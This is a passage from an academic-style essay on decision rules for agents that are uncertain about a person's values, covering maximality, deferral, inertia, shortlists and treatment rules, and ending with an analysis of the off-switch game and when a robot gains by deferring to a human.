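Suppose the true w is 0.3, but the agent's set includes only values of w in [0.55, 0.65]. B ranks first under every utility in the set, at least 0.3 ahead of C, so under either maximality or the unanimity rule the agent takes B and has no reason to ask. At w = 0.3, B is worth 5.9 and C is worth 7.1, so the person loses 1.2. D is worth 7.0, which makes B the third-best of the five options.

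The size of the loss depends on which options the agent has. If it can choose only between A and D, it values A at 5.5 or more and D at 4.5 or less, so it takes A. At the true weight, A is worth 3 and D is worth 7, so the same error about w now leads to a loss of 4.

An agent that holds [0.25, 0.65] permits B, C and D, and defers under the unanimity rule. If the person can answer correctly, deferring recovers the 1.2, so it is worthwhile if asking reduces utility by less than that. But the wider set does worse when the narrower one would have been right. If w is 0.6 and nobody can answer, an agent that picks at random from B, C and D gets 5.67 on average, while the agent with [0.55, 0.65] gets 6.8. With the wider set, the question the agent asks or the number of options it permits is at least a visible sign of the problem, whereas an agent with the narrow set behaves exactly as it would if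 that set were right.

The cost is of a different kind when the person's values really are open. Let T be [0.4, 0.8], and let the agent learn [0.55, 0.65] from forced choices. It takes B, which T also permits, so on the parity view the person has lost nothing that their values count as a loss. The agent has still made a choice that belonged to the person, who might have wanted C and had every right to it. An evaluation that only checks whether the agent's action was acceptable would miss this. (An agent can also narrow its set through its own past choices, which is a separate matter.)

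### Letting people answer "incomparable"

An obvious remedy is to stop forcing the person to choose a single option. Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate this in a small synthetic problem, in which a person with two utilities may select one option or keep both. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on the two utilities and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. Neither is better on both utilities, so the person keeps both options. From 100 such choices, the learner recovers two utilities that reproduce the person's choices. However, it can recover each utility only up to an order-preserving transformation, which is enough to identify undominated options but not the rate at which the person would trade one value for the other.

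The four-answer method of Drago and colleagues gives each answer a score and makes higher-scoring answers more probable. With two values, the scores are

- first option better: (d₁ + d₂)/2,
- second option better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2,
- indifferent: α,
- incomparable: γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β.

Here α and β describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. For B against C, d₁ is 3 and d₂ is −3. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts "incomparable" about 64% of the time, "indifferent" 21%, and each of the two preferences about 8%.

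The learned set can still be too narrow. The conflict between the values enters the formula only through the product of γ and |d₁ − d₂|, so a sensitive person with mild conflicts gives the same answers as an insensitive person with severe ones. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ in advance, preferably at or above its true value. If the designer sets it 2.5 times too high, the learned conflict shrinks to 40% of its true size. Weights from 0 to 1 on the learned utilities then correspond to weights from only 0.3 to 0.7 on the true ones. If the person's values leave all of [0, 1] open, the agent drops A and D without justification, and more answers of the same kind will never correct this error.

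This is at least the safer error, because the learned range lies inside the true range. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two values, every policy found by weighting the learned utilities is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones, though this method misses some legitimate policies. With three or more values, infinitely many sets of utilities can produce the same answers, and the guarantees weaken.

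They also prove that if the learner finds the best possible fit, the error in the predicted answers falls in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows. If it finds only a local best fit, their bound includes another term that doesn't shrink with more data and is larger when incomparable answers are more common. They give a procedure that avoids this problem for two values. The evidence so far is almost entirely mathematical, with an illustration in a simulated grid world, so we don't yet know how well the model fits people's actual use of the "incomparable" answer.

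Behavioural research gives some reason for optimism. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and co-workers, in which people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. Incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard model did. In a 1992 experiment, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people defer more when the options conflict. But Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when options are similarly attractive, so deferring doesn't always indicate a conflict of values.

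### Learning gaps from complete rankings

Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, try to infer which pairs a person leaves unranked without asking about them. They assume that a person's rankings come from a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open, and that someone who has to produce a complete list follows this order, with occasional errors, and fills the gaps arbitrarily. If a listener puts sound 3 above sound 7 in some lists and below it in others, the model can explain this by leaving the pair unranked. The model builds each partial order from several complete rankings, placing one item above another only if all of them agree. This is a form of the multi-utility condition, and with one ranking the model reduces to a standard model of complete preferences.

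Li and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover partial orders they had generated themselves, with ten items and five simulated people. The results depended mostly on how many items each list contained.

| Items per list | Share of inferred rankings that were correct | Share of true rankings found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.684 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 0.649 | 0.669 | 0.659 |
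| 10 | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.811 |

About two thirds of the rankings that the method inferred from lists of two were wrong. The true order either left the pair open or ranked it the other way round. An agent that acted on these results would have the false precision that the method was meant to avoid. The errors are partly due to a lack of data, since the simulated people gave the same number of lists in each case, but a list of ten items contains 45 comparisons and a list of two contains one. The test shows that a few pairwise questions per person aren't enough, but it doesn't show that they are worse than longer lists for a fixed number of comparisons.

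They then applied the method to 46 listeners who each made 30 comparisons among twelve sounds. About 80% of the listeners gave cyclic answers, such as preferring sound A to B, B to C, and C to A. On WAIC, a measure of predictive fit where lower is better, the partial-order model scored about 1,594, against 2,047 and 3,182 for two models with complete rankings. The partial-order model sorted the listeners into groups, several of which had many unranked sounds at the top and a few clearly inferior ones at the bottom.

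A better fit doesn't establish that the listeners' preferences had gaps. Li and colleagues point out that a partial order may fit better even when a complete ranking is justified, if it describes the data more simply. Their last experiment, in which 111 people in Ghana ranked varieties of sweet potato, illustrates this. The partial orders the model inferred were nearly complete, yet the model again predicted better than models with complete rankings, which surprised the researchers.

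### Mistaking noise for conflict

A learner that finds gaps too readily makes the opposite error and ends up with too wide a set. Suppose a person's values fix w at 0.55, so that T permits only B, but the person judges each option's utility with an independent random error of standard deviation 1, the noise level in the simulation by Benavoli and colleagues. They will choose C over B 42% of the time, A over B 21% of the time, and D over C 10% of the time. If the learner assumes that every answer sincerely expresses some legitimate weight, it can explain A over B only by a weight above 5/7 and D over C only by a weight below 2/7. Within a few dozen answers, it will probably have widened the range enough to permit A, B, C and D.

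The "incomparable" answer can be misread in the same way. Drago and colleagues say someone might give it because of a real conflict between values, but also because of incomplete information, an ambiguous question or irrationality. Their method assumes that the reason is conflict. They report that the more usual practice is to treat such answers as errors and discard them, which also discards the evidence of real conflict.

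A designer can estimate the noise by including some comparisons in which one option is better on both values, and counting how often people choose the worse one. The person in this example will choose E over B about 3% of the time, although B is better on both values and no weight between 0 and 1 could justify the choice. The designer can then attribute to conflict only the extra reversals that appear when each option is better on one value. The estimate will be imperfect, because people may make more mistakes when weighing a difficult trade-off than when one option is better on both values. Some of the extra reversals would then be noise, and the set would still be somewhat too wide.

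## When nearly every option is permitted

If a utility set is too wide, the agent can end up with permission to do almost anything. This suggests an argument against maximality:

1. An agent may take any maximal option.
2. When the utility set is wide, nearly every option is maximal.
3. Some of those options are plainly wrong.
4. Therefore, either maximality or the utility set is at fault.

The five-option menu gives the argument some support. Suppose the agent knows only that w lies in [0, 1], and the person's true weight is 0.3. At that weight, A is worth 3.0, B 5.9, C 7.1, D 7.0 and E 4.0. Maximality permits A and forbids E, although E is better than A for this person. An agent that picks at random from A, B, C and D gets 5.75 on average, compared with 7.1 for the best option. Picking at random from all five would average 5.4, so maximality improves the average by only 0.35.

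E is forbidden because B and C both beat it at every weight, while A is permitted because no single option beats it at every weight. An agent that gives up E loses nothing if it takes B or C instead, and does worse only if it takes A. An option is forbidden when the agent could certainly improve on it, so a permitted option may still be a poor one and isn't necessarily better than a forbidden one.

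### Cases where most options survive

The claim that nearly every option is permitted holds for some menus but not others. Nakharutai and colleagues give two examples where it is at least partly true. Their examples use sets of probabilities instead of sets of utility functions, but five states with uncertain probabilities behave just like five values with uncertain weights.

In one example, an investor chooses among ten stocks whose payoffs depend on which of five economic scenarios occurs. The investor knows each scenario's probability only to within a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4. Given these ranges, six of the ten stocks are maximal. That number shouldn't be taken as typical, because Nakharutai and colleagues adapted the example from earlier work and slightly widened the ranges so that more than three stocks would be maximal.

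In the other example, a classifier has to decide which of three labels apply to an item, and loses one point for each label it gets wrong. The probabilities that the labels apply lie in [0.4, 0.8], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7]. Each range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so either "applies" or "doesn't apply" could be the better guess for each label, and all eight possible answers are maximal. With ten labels like this, all 1,024 answers would be maximal. If the classifier learned that the second label's probability was at most 0.45, the four answers that include that label would no longer be maximal.

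### Treatment rules for patients with unknown preferences

Medical statisticians have met the same problem in real data. A trial can measure how a drug affects symptoms and weight, but it can't establish how much a future patient will care about each. In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) therefore proposed rules that return a set of treatments instead of one. A clinician states how large a difference in each outcome must be to matter. The rule returns a treatment alone if it brings a significant improvement on one outcome without a significant loss on the other. Otherwise, it returns both treatments, and the clinician chooses between them.

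They applied this to CATIE, a large American trial of schizophrenia drugs. The two outcomes were symptoms and body mass index (BMI), and the threshold for each was a difference of five percentile points. The results differed sharply between two groups of patients.

The first group had stopped their initial drug because of side effects. Laber and colleagues compared olanzapine with three other drugs grouped as a single alternative. According to their fitted model, olanzapine improved a typical patient's symptoms by about 6.5 points and worsened BMI by about 8. Because both differences are significant and favor opposite treatments, the rule kept both treatments for all 295 patients.

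The second group had stopped taking the initial drug because it didn't work. Clozapine improved a typical patient's symptoms by about 19 points and worsened BMI by only about 2, so the rule recommended clozapine alone for most patients. It kept both treatments for roughly the quarter of patients with the best BMI, whose BMI was predicted to worsen more. The second group had only 56 patients, so the estimates are rough, but the comparison still shows that the rule can narrow the options when two outcomes compete.

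This result depends heavily on the thresholds. If the utility set contained every possible weighting of symptoms against BMI, maximality would keep both treatments whenever clozapine was predicted to do even slightly worse on BMI. The threshold that Laber and colleagues chose makes the rule more decisive by adding a value judgement that a loss of two points is too small to matter.

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, extended the method and used it to choose among the five drugs available in the first phase of CATIE. They compared several rules for eliminating drugs, with these results:

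| A drug survives if | Average number surviving, out of 5 | Share of patient states where the rule removed at least one drug |
|---|---|---|
| it is best under some fixed weighting of the outcomes | 2.26 | 100% |
| no other drug beats it on both outcomes | 4.14 | 68% |
| no other drug beats it by a margin that matters | 4.30 | 55% |
| no other drug beats it by a margin that matters, whatever treatment plan follows | 2.56 | 100% |

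The jump from 2.26 to 4.14 has two causes, which the comparison doesn't separate. The first rule assumes that the patient's preferences are a weighted sum of the outcomes and that the weights stay the same throughout treatment, while the second drops both assumptions. The last rule is much stricter because a drug must be acceptable under every later plan that counts as reasonable under the method, while the two rules above it require only one such plan.

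Lizotte and Laber regard the larger numbers as an advantage. If two rules are acceptable for an application, they prefer the one that gives the decision-maker more choice. They illustrate this with treatments that score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4.9, 4.9) on two outcomes. No weighting makes the moderate treatment best, yet some patients will want it. They would even like to keep a fourth treatment that scores (4.6, 4.6). The moderate one dominates it, but the difference is small, and the two outcomes may leave out something that matters, such as whether a patient is allergic to the better drug or unable to afford it.

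This attitude makes sense because a doctor and a patient choose from the list. Milani Fard and Pineau make a similar point in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014), using a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients and 19 treatments. Their lists are built differently, with remission as the only outcome and a treatment included if it is nearly as good as the best. The doctor sets a tolerance for how much worse the results may be, even if he or she always picks the worst treatment listed. The larger the tolerance, the more the choice relies on the doctor's judgement rather than the system.

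Laber and colleagues also simulated clinicians choosing from the treatments a rule recommended. In their three simulated populations, 10%, 45% and 80% of patients faced treatments with significant but opposite effects on the two outcomes. One clinician picked the better of the recommended treatments for the patient 75% of the time, and another always picked the worst. In the 10% population, even the clinician who always picked the worst did better than one who had no rule and chose correctly 75% of the time. As conflict between the outcomes became more common, the rule removed fewer treatments, and its advantage over unaided choice shrank towards zero.

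They also tested rules that assume one fixed trade-off for all patients. These did well in the 10% population unless the assumed trade-off was badly wrong. In the other two populations, a slightly wrong trade-off could leave the patient almost as badly off as always taking the worst recommended treatment. The 75% clinician's results stayed fairly stable throughout, but this was because they assumed the clinician knew something about the patient that the rule did not. An agent that picks at random between two treatments will be right only half the time.

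### Whether a permitted option can be wrong

The argument against maximality says that some permitted options are plainly wrong. Whether this is true depends on why the set is wide.

If the target set really is [0, 1], nothing in the person's values as a whole puts B above A, so permitting A, B, C and D is correct. A critic who still thinks that A is unacceptable must have some view about w. If that view is well founded, the fault lies in the utility set, because the designer should have used the evidence for that view to narrow the set. Evidence that w is below 5/7, for example, is enough to eliminate A.

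Now suppose that the person's weight is exactly 0.3 and the agent doesn't know it. Option A is wrong for this person, but the agent can't tell that from what it knows. Here the argument fails because it uses "may" in two senses. If "may" means that the agent's evidence doesn't rule the option out, the agent may take A, but A isn't plainly wrong on that evidence. If it means that the person's values allow the option, A is wrong, but maximality doesn't imply that the agent may take it.

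Part of the objection survives, though. An agent that knows only that w is in [0, 1] can still work out that A might turn out 10 points worse than another option, while B can be at most 5 points worse. Taking A anyway looks reckless, even though nothing dominates it. Being undominated is therefore a minimum requirement for a sensible choice, and under ignorance it is probably not enough. (Sen defends choosing any maximal option when the alternative is not choosing at all, which is a separate issue, and a series of permitted choices can also add up to a dominated result.)

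### Breaking ties without changing the set

One remedy is to leave the utility set as it is and add a rule for choosing among the options it permits. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed this idea in *Hard Choices* (1986). In his theory, the agent first keeps the E-admissible options, which are those that are best under at least one permissible way of evaluating them. If several remain, it may apply a second criterion to those options only, such as security, which compares options by their worst possible results. For Levi, the agent uses the second criterion because it has to decide before the conflict between its values is settled, and it still regards all of the evaluations as permissible.

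With w in [0, 1], the first step leaves A, B, C and D. Their lowest possible utilities are 0, 5, 5 and 0, so security selects B or C. The choice of first step can affect the result. If the menu also includes the compromise option F (6.4, 6.4), F has the best worst case, but Levi's first step removes it because it is never the best option. If the agent used maximality as its first step, F would remain and security would select it.

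Another possible tie-breaker is minimum regret, which selects the option with the smallest *maximum regret*. An option's maximum regret is the most it could lose compared with the best alternative under any utility function in the set. For the original five options and w in [0, 1], the largest losses occur at w = 0 or w = 1.

| Option | Loss at w = 0 | Loss at w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
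| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Minimizing maximum regret also selects B or C. If the true weight is 0.3 and the agent tosses a coin between them, it gets 6.5 on average instead of 5.75. Nakharutai and colleagues prove that the option with the least maximum regret is always maximal, but further down the ranking a non-maximal option can place above a maximal one. E has a lower maximum regret than A or D, so an agent that permitted every option with a maximum regret of 6 or less would readmit E but exclude A and D.

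Minimum regret has two well-known weaknesses. One is that the agent's choice can depend on options it doesn't take. Adding an option G (12, 0) to the menu raises C's maximum regret from 5 to 7 and leaves B's at 5, so the agent now takes B. Adding (0, 12) instead makes it take C, even though the agent learns nothing from either new option about how B compares with C.

The rule's other weakness is that it compares the sizes of losses under different utility functions. Suppose the set contains only the functions for w = 0 and w = 1, and the designer multiplies the second function by 3. The rankings stay the same, so maximality and the unanimity rule still give the same results. But B's maximum regret becomes 6 and C's becomes 15, so minimum regret now selects B alone. A designer who learned the functions only from people's choices may have no good reason to prefer one scale to the other.

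Lizotte and Laber's "practical domination" uses thresholds instead. One option eliminates another if the other is significantly worse on some outcome and not significantly better on any. In the five-option example, if a difference has to exceed 2.5 points to matter, B eliminates A, because A is 5 points worse on the second value and only 2 points better on the first. C eliminates D in the same way, and B and C both remain.

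Under this rule, adding an option can leave fewer to choose from. Lizotte and Laber give an example with a threshold of 0.5 and treatments that score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6). If only the first and last are available, both survive. If all three are available, the first eliminates the second and the second eliminates the third, so only the first survives. Lizotte and Laber consider this unacceptable, so they use a stricter test that never eliminates an option that is even slightly better on some outcome. They suggest attaching a warning to options like A, which offer a trivial gain for a serious loss.

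A designer can also build in a preference for balance. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses Lorenz dominance, which adds fairness to the usual comparison. With two values, one option beats another if its lower score and its total are both at least as high, and at least one of them is higher. B and C each have a lower score of 5 and a total of 13, so they eliminate A and D, which each have a lower score of 0 and a total of 10. This seems reasonable if the scores measure the interests of two people who matter equally. It is harder to justify if they describe one person's values, since that person may care much more about the first value.

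### Shortlists of a fixed length

When somebody will inspect the options before choosing, the main problem with a wide set may be the length of the list. Nakharutai and colleagues study rules that return at most k options, where the designer chooses k to suit the time or attention available. In terms of utilities, the most that the agent could lose by having x instead of y is

L(y, x) = the maximum of u(y) − u(x) over every u in U.

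They propose two ways of scoring a shortlist S, and in both cases the rule returns the shortlist with the lowest score:

- **Minimax:** the minimum, over x in S, of the maximum of L(y, x) over the rejected options y.
- **Maximin:** the maximum, over the rejected options y, of the minimum of L(y, x) over x in S.

Minimax and maximin can be seen as games against an opponent who wants the agent to regret its shortlist, and they differ in who moves first. Under minimax, the agent picks an option from the shortlist, and the opponent then picks the rejected option that could beat it by the most. Under maximin, the opponent picks a rejected option first, and the agent responds with the shortlisted option that best limits the loss.

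The two rules give different shortlists for the five-option menu with w in [0, 1] and k = 2. Maximin returns B and C. The agent can answer A with B, or D with C, and lose at most 2 in either case. Minimax returns either B and D or A and C, with a score of 3. If the agent commits to B, the rejected option that could beat it by the most is D, by 5, so the rule puts D on the list to keep the opponent from naming it. The resulting shortlist is an odd one to give a person, because it pairs a sensible option with its most dangerous rival.

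Maximin isn't ideal either if the person choosing from the list knows their own values. Someone who knows w and picks the better of B and C can lose up to 2 compared with the best option on the full menu, while picking the better of A and D loses at most 1.5, at w = 0.5. If the agent has to choose instead, A and D is a terrible list, because either option can lose 10. Maximin suits an uninformed chooser better than an informed one because it assumes the chooser doesn't yet know which utility function is right.

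Minimax is much easier to compute than maximin. The agent calculates L for every pair of options and sorts the results, which takes polynomial time. For maximin, Nakharutai and colleagues prove that deciding whether a shortlist of size k can achieve a given score is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works in all cases. Their algorithm may have to check every possible shortlist. With 20 options and k = 3 there are only 1,140 shortlists, but with 1,000 options and k = 5 there are about 8 trillion.

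They then tested how often the rules return only maximal options. Each of the 500 runs used 20 options, exactly six of them maximal, and a set of 20 probability distributions over five states. They also tried a "greedy" shortcut that builds the list by repeatedly adding the remaining option with the least maximum regret. The table gives the share of runs in which every option on the list was maximal.

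| Length of list (k) | Minimax | Maximin | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 100% | 37.0% |
| 6 | 44.0% | 100% | 15.8% |

All three methods always included at least one maximal option, and Nakharutai and colleagues prove that minimax and maximin must do so. Minimax does worse as the list grows because it fills the list with rivals of a single option, and these can include dominated options that are nearly as good as the options that dominate them. Still, 88% of the options on minimax's six-item lists were maximal, so a list usually had no more than one or two that weren't.

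A further test checked whether the rules' scores show when the list contains every maximal option. A negative score guarantees that it does, and the rule can then return exactly the maximal options. When there were ten maximal options and room for ten on the list, maximin had a negative score in all 100 runs and minimax in 28. Nakharutai and colleagues recommend maximin whenever it is feasible to compute. The tests used randomly generated problems of one modest size and measured agreement with maximality, not how well people choose from the resulting lists.

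These rules can also choose entirely different options when k changes, which may surprise a person who uses them. In one of Nakharutai and colleagues' examples, the best list of length one contains only the fourth option, while the best list of length two contains the first and second. Ranking the options individually and taking the top k would avoid this, but could fill the list with near-copies of the same option.

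### Decisiveness without new information

One objection to all of these rules is that the agent learns nothing about the person's values by applying a tie-breaker, yet it then acts as if it had an answer. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) states the underlying principle that any two undominated points with different scores involve a trade-off, so choosing between them requires information about preferences.

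The objection is strongest against rules that conceal such information. A threshold of 2.5 eliminates A, although A is the best option for anyone with a weight above 5/7. It therefore assumes that no legitimate weight is that high, or that a gain of 2 on the first value can never justify a loss of 5 on the second. Lorenz dominance assumes that balance is good. If the person's true weight is 0.9, A is worth 9.0, B 7.7 and C 5.3. Any tie-breaker that selects B or C then leaves the person worse off than A would, with no evidence against A.

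An agent that has to act still needs some way of picking. It could pick at random from all four options, but in this example a coin toss between B and C is better. At every weight w, the scores of A and D add up to 10 and those of B and C add up to 13, so the random pick averages 5.75 and the coin toss averages 6.5. Because the coin toss has a higher expected score under every utility function in the set, an agent can reject the random pick without assuming anything new about the person's values. This depends on the scores in this example and won't always hold.

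The calculation doesn't justify ruling out A itself, which is worth 10 if w is 1. For that, the agent also needs a reason to avoid large possible losses. If the set is wide because the agent doesn't know the person's values and can't ask, most people would probably want someone acting for them to be cautious. This assumption may be wrong, but it doesn't require the agent to pretend to know w. If the set is wide because the person's values really are open, caution is harder to defend. A is then as legitimate a choice as B, and an agent that always takes B or C denies the person options they were entitled to. The agent would do better to show the person the list.

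The agent should also keep its tie-breaker separate from its beliefs about the person. If it chooses B by minimum regret and later treats that choice as evidence that w is below 5/7, it will have made up information about the person. As a simple safeguard, it can report the maximum regret along with the choice. Minimum regret selects B or C whether w lies in [0, 1] or in [0.4, 0.6], so the choice alone doesn't show how uncertain the agent was. The maximum regret is 5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

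## When the agent keeps waiting or asking

A tie-breaker lets an agent act while the functions in its utility set still disagree. A more cautious designer may prefer an agent that holds back until the functions agree. Two well-known rules do this, and either can paralyse the agent. The unanimity rule makes the agent defer to a person when the functions disagree. Under the *inertia assumption*, from the economist Truman Bewley, the agent keeps the default without consulting anyone, and moves only to an alternative that is better under every utility in the set.

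### Inertia and the default

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, removed the completeness assumption from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added inertia. He wanted a rigorous version of Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. (Bewley first circulated the work in 1986.) In his theory the agent has a set of probabilities, but the condition has the same form for a set of utilities. If d is the default, the agent may move to x only if

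u(x) > u(d) for every u in U.

Several options may pass this test. The table below assumes that the agent then ignores any option that another one dominates.

| Default | w in [0, 1] | w in [0.4, 0.6] | w in [0.55, 0.65] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | keeps A | moves to B or C | moves to B |
| B | keeps B | keeps B | keeps B |
| C | keeps C | keeps C | moves to B |
| D | keeps D | moves to B or C | moves to B |
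| E | moves to B or C | moves to B or C | moves to B |

With E as the default and w in [0, 1], the agent may move to B or C, because both dominate E. With B as the default and w in [0.4, 0.6], it never moves, because A and D are worth less than B throughout that range and C is worth less than B when w is above 0.5. An agent that starts with C keeps C for similar reasons, so two agents with the same menu and utility set can settle permanently on different options.

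A poor default can even work out better than a good one. Suppose the true weight is 0.3 and the agent knows only that w is in [0, 1]. If it starts with A, which is worth 3.0, it keeps A. If it starts with E, which is worth 4.0, it moves to B or C, and the person gets 5.9 or 7.1. The agent can leave E because E is mediocre on both values, but A's score of 10 on the first value keeps the agent from switching to any alternative.

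The central problem of *Knightian decision theory* is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality. One argument for inertia is that people build plans around whatever is already in place, so only a change needs a reason. This seems fair if the person chose the default, but it is much less convincing if the default is a factory setting or if doing nothing lets things get worse. An agent that looks after a sick patient can't preserve the patient's present condition by doing nothing, because the default is whatever course the illness takes without intervention.

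The two rules behave differently on random menus. Suppose again that k utility functions rank n options independently and without ties. Under the unanimity rule, the agent defers unless the same option comes first under every function, which happens with probability 1/n^(k−1). Under inertia, the agent keeps the default when no option dominates it. If the default is a random member of the menu, this happens with probability S(n, k)/n, where S(n, k) is the expected number of maximal options from the earlier calculation.

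| Utility functions | Unanimity: defers, 10 options | Unanimity: defers, 100 options | Inertia: stuck, 10 options | Inertia: stuck, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.99% | 51% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 81% | 44% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% | 94% |

With a longer menu, it is less likely that one option is best under every utility function, but more likely that some option dominates the default. The functions in a real utility set are not independent, so both outcomes will usually be more likely than they would be under independence.

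### When nobody answers

If the agent asks and nobody replies in time, the person gets the default. The unanimity rule can therefore produce a dominated outcome. For example, with w in [0, 1] and E as the default, the agent asks under this rule, and without a reply the person is left with E, although B and C are better under every utility in the set. Inertia can't produce a dominated outcome on a finite menu, because the agent always switches away from a dominated default.

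A designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent something better than the default to fall back on. Suppose w is really 0.3 and the person, who would choose C, replies half the time. An agent that asks, and leaves E in place when no reply arrives, gets 5.55 on average. An agent that never asks and tosses a coin between B and C gets 6.5. An agent that asks as often as the first, but tosses the coin when no reply arrives, gets 6.8.

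### Buridan's ass

In an old puzzle, a donkey stands between two haystacks, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. Sen distinguishes two versions. If the donkey is indifferent between the haystacks, both are best options and it can eat from either. If it can't rank them, neither is best, but both are still maximal, meaning that no available option is better. A maximal option is all the donkey needs. If it holds out for a best one, it starves, which is worse than eating from either haystack.

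The puzzle is a case against the unanimity rule, at least when there is nobody to ask. It is not a case against inertia, since a donkey that followed Bewley's rule would survive. Starvation is its default, and both haystacks dominate that. (Having reached one haystack, it would never leave for the other.)

An agent that acts for someone else may have reason to ask that person, unlike the donkey, which has nobody to consult and is deciding only for itself. The person may know which option is better, and the decision may also be theirs to make. Sen's paper supports the second point. Under "process significance", he allows that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Someone could be content with B or C and still object to an agent picking one for them.

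This reply is weaker if the person's own values are unsettled, because the person is then in the donkey's position too. Asking still leaves the decision to the right person, but it doesn't produce a ranking, and the person may reasonably answer that either option will do. The agent should then follow Sen's advice again and pick one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot that is unsure of a person's single utility function gains by asking. The robot has an action in mind that would change the person's utility by U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two moves,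 is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational person allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones, so by waiting the robot gets the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than max(E[U], 0), and is strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, if the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.08. If the standard deviation is 2, waiting is worth 1.40.

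The gain shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident, and is only 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5. But it stays positive, and the model has no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues correctly present this result as a reason for a robot to leave its off switch alone. The result also gives the robot a reason to ask before every action, so it never stops asking.

People make mistakes, which weakens the case for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the action with probability

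1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Like the robot in the earlier example that was certain of w, a robot that is certain of U does best by waiting only if the person is perfectly rational. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait: their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

In the extreme case, the person's answer doesn't depend on U. If they allow every action with the same probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. If they approve every request without reading it, p is 1, and the result is the same as if the robot had acted without asking.

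### Deferring when payoffs are vectors

Benavoli and colleagues extend this kind of game to a person with several utilities. Each payoff becomes a vector with one entry per utility, and the robot can compare two payoffs only if one dominates the other. If the robot defers, the person follows Bewley's inertia rule, accepting the act the robot proposes only if it is better than the status quo under every utility.

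Their Proposition 5 covers four cases:

| | Robot is certain of the utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is always dominated | It depends on the case |

We can check these results with the five options. Suppose the person's two utilities are the two scores, and the robot knows them. If the status quo is E and the robot proposes B, a rational person accepts, so deferring yields (8, 5), the same as acting. If the status quo is C, the person can't rank B against it and keeps C, so deferring yields (5, 8), the same as doing nothing. No alternative dominates deferring in either case.

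If the person mistakenly rejects B in place of E 10% of the time, deferring yields (7.6, 4.9) on average. Acting yields B's (8, 5), which dominates that, as the proposition claims. But if the status quo is C and the person mistakenly accepts B 30% of the time, deferring yields (5.9, 7.1) on average. Neither B's (8, 5) nor C's (5, 8) dominates that, so it is too strong to call deferring "always dominated" when the two options are incomparable.

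The claim about a rational person and an uncertain robot has a similar gap. Its proof applies the argument from the single-utility game to each utility separately. This works only if the person gets the better of the two options on every utility at once, and no single option provides this when the utilities conflict.

Suppose the robot believes that the new act's gains on the two utilities are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting is worth 1 on each utility, but deferring is worth only 0.91 because the person accepts only if both gains are positive. Acting therefore dominates deferring. Deferring avoids acts that are bad on both utilities, which raises the average by about 0.01. But the gains conflict about 27% of the time, and the person then keeps the status quo, which lowers the average by about 0.10. If the correlation between the gains is 0.5, conflicts are less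 common and deferring is worth 1.01, slightly more than acting.

Benavoli and colleagues limit their claim to "the dominance case", where one action is strictly better than the other. Otherwise, they write, the robot is undecided and takes no action. The proposition is correct with this restriction, but it helps an uncertain robot less than it seems to, because the robot has to decide whether to ask before it knows whether the gains conflict.

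With one utility and a rational person, an uncertain robot does best by deferring. With several utilities, the proposition shows at most that deferring is undominated and therefore permitted, and other moves may be permitted too. When the status quo is C and the robot proposes B, acting yields (8, 5), while deferring and doing nothing both yield (5, 8), so no payoff dominates another. Under maximality, the robot may therefore impose B on someone who would have kept C. Under the unanimity rule, none of the three moves qualifies, including asking. If the robot then takes no action, the person keeps C, just as if the robot's designer had chosen inertia.

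Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often when it has several utilities, since these are harder to estimate than one. This is plausible for uncertainty that data can reduce. But the robot is undecided between (8, 5) and (5, 8) even when it knows both utilities exactly.

### When messages have a cost

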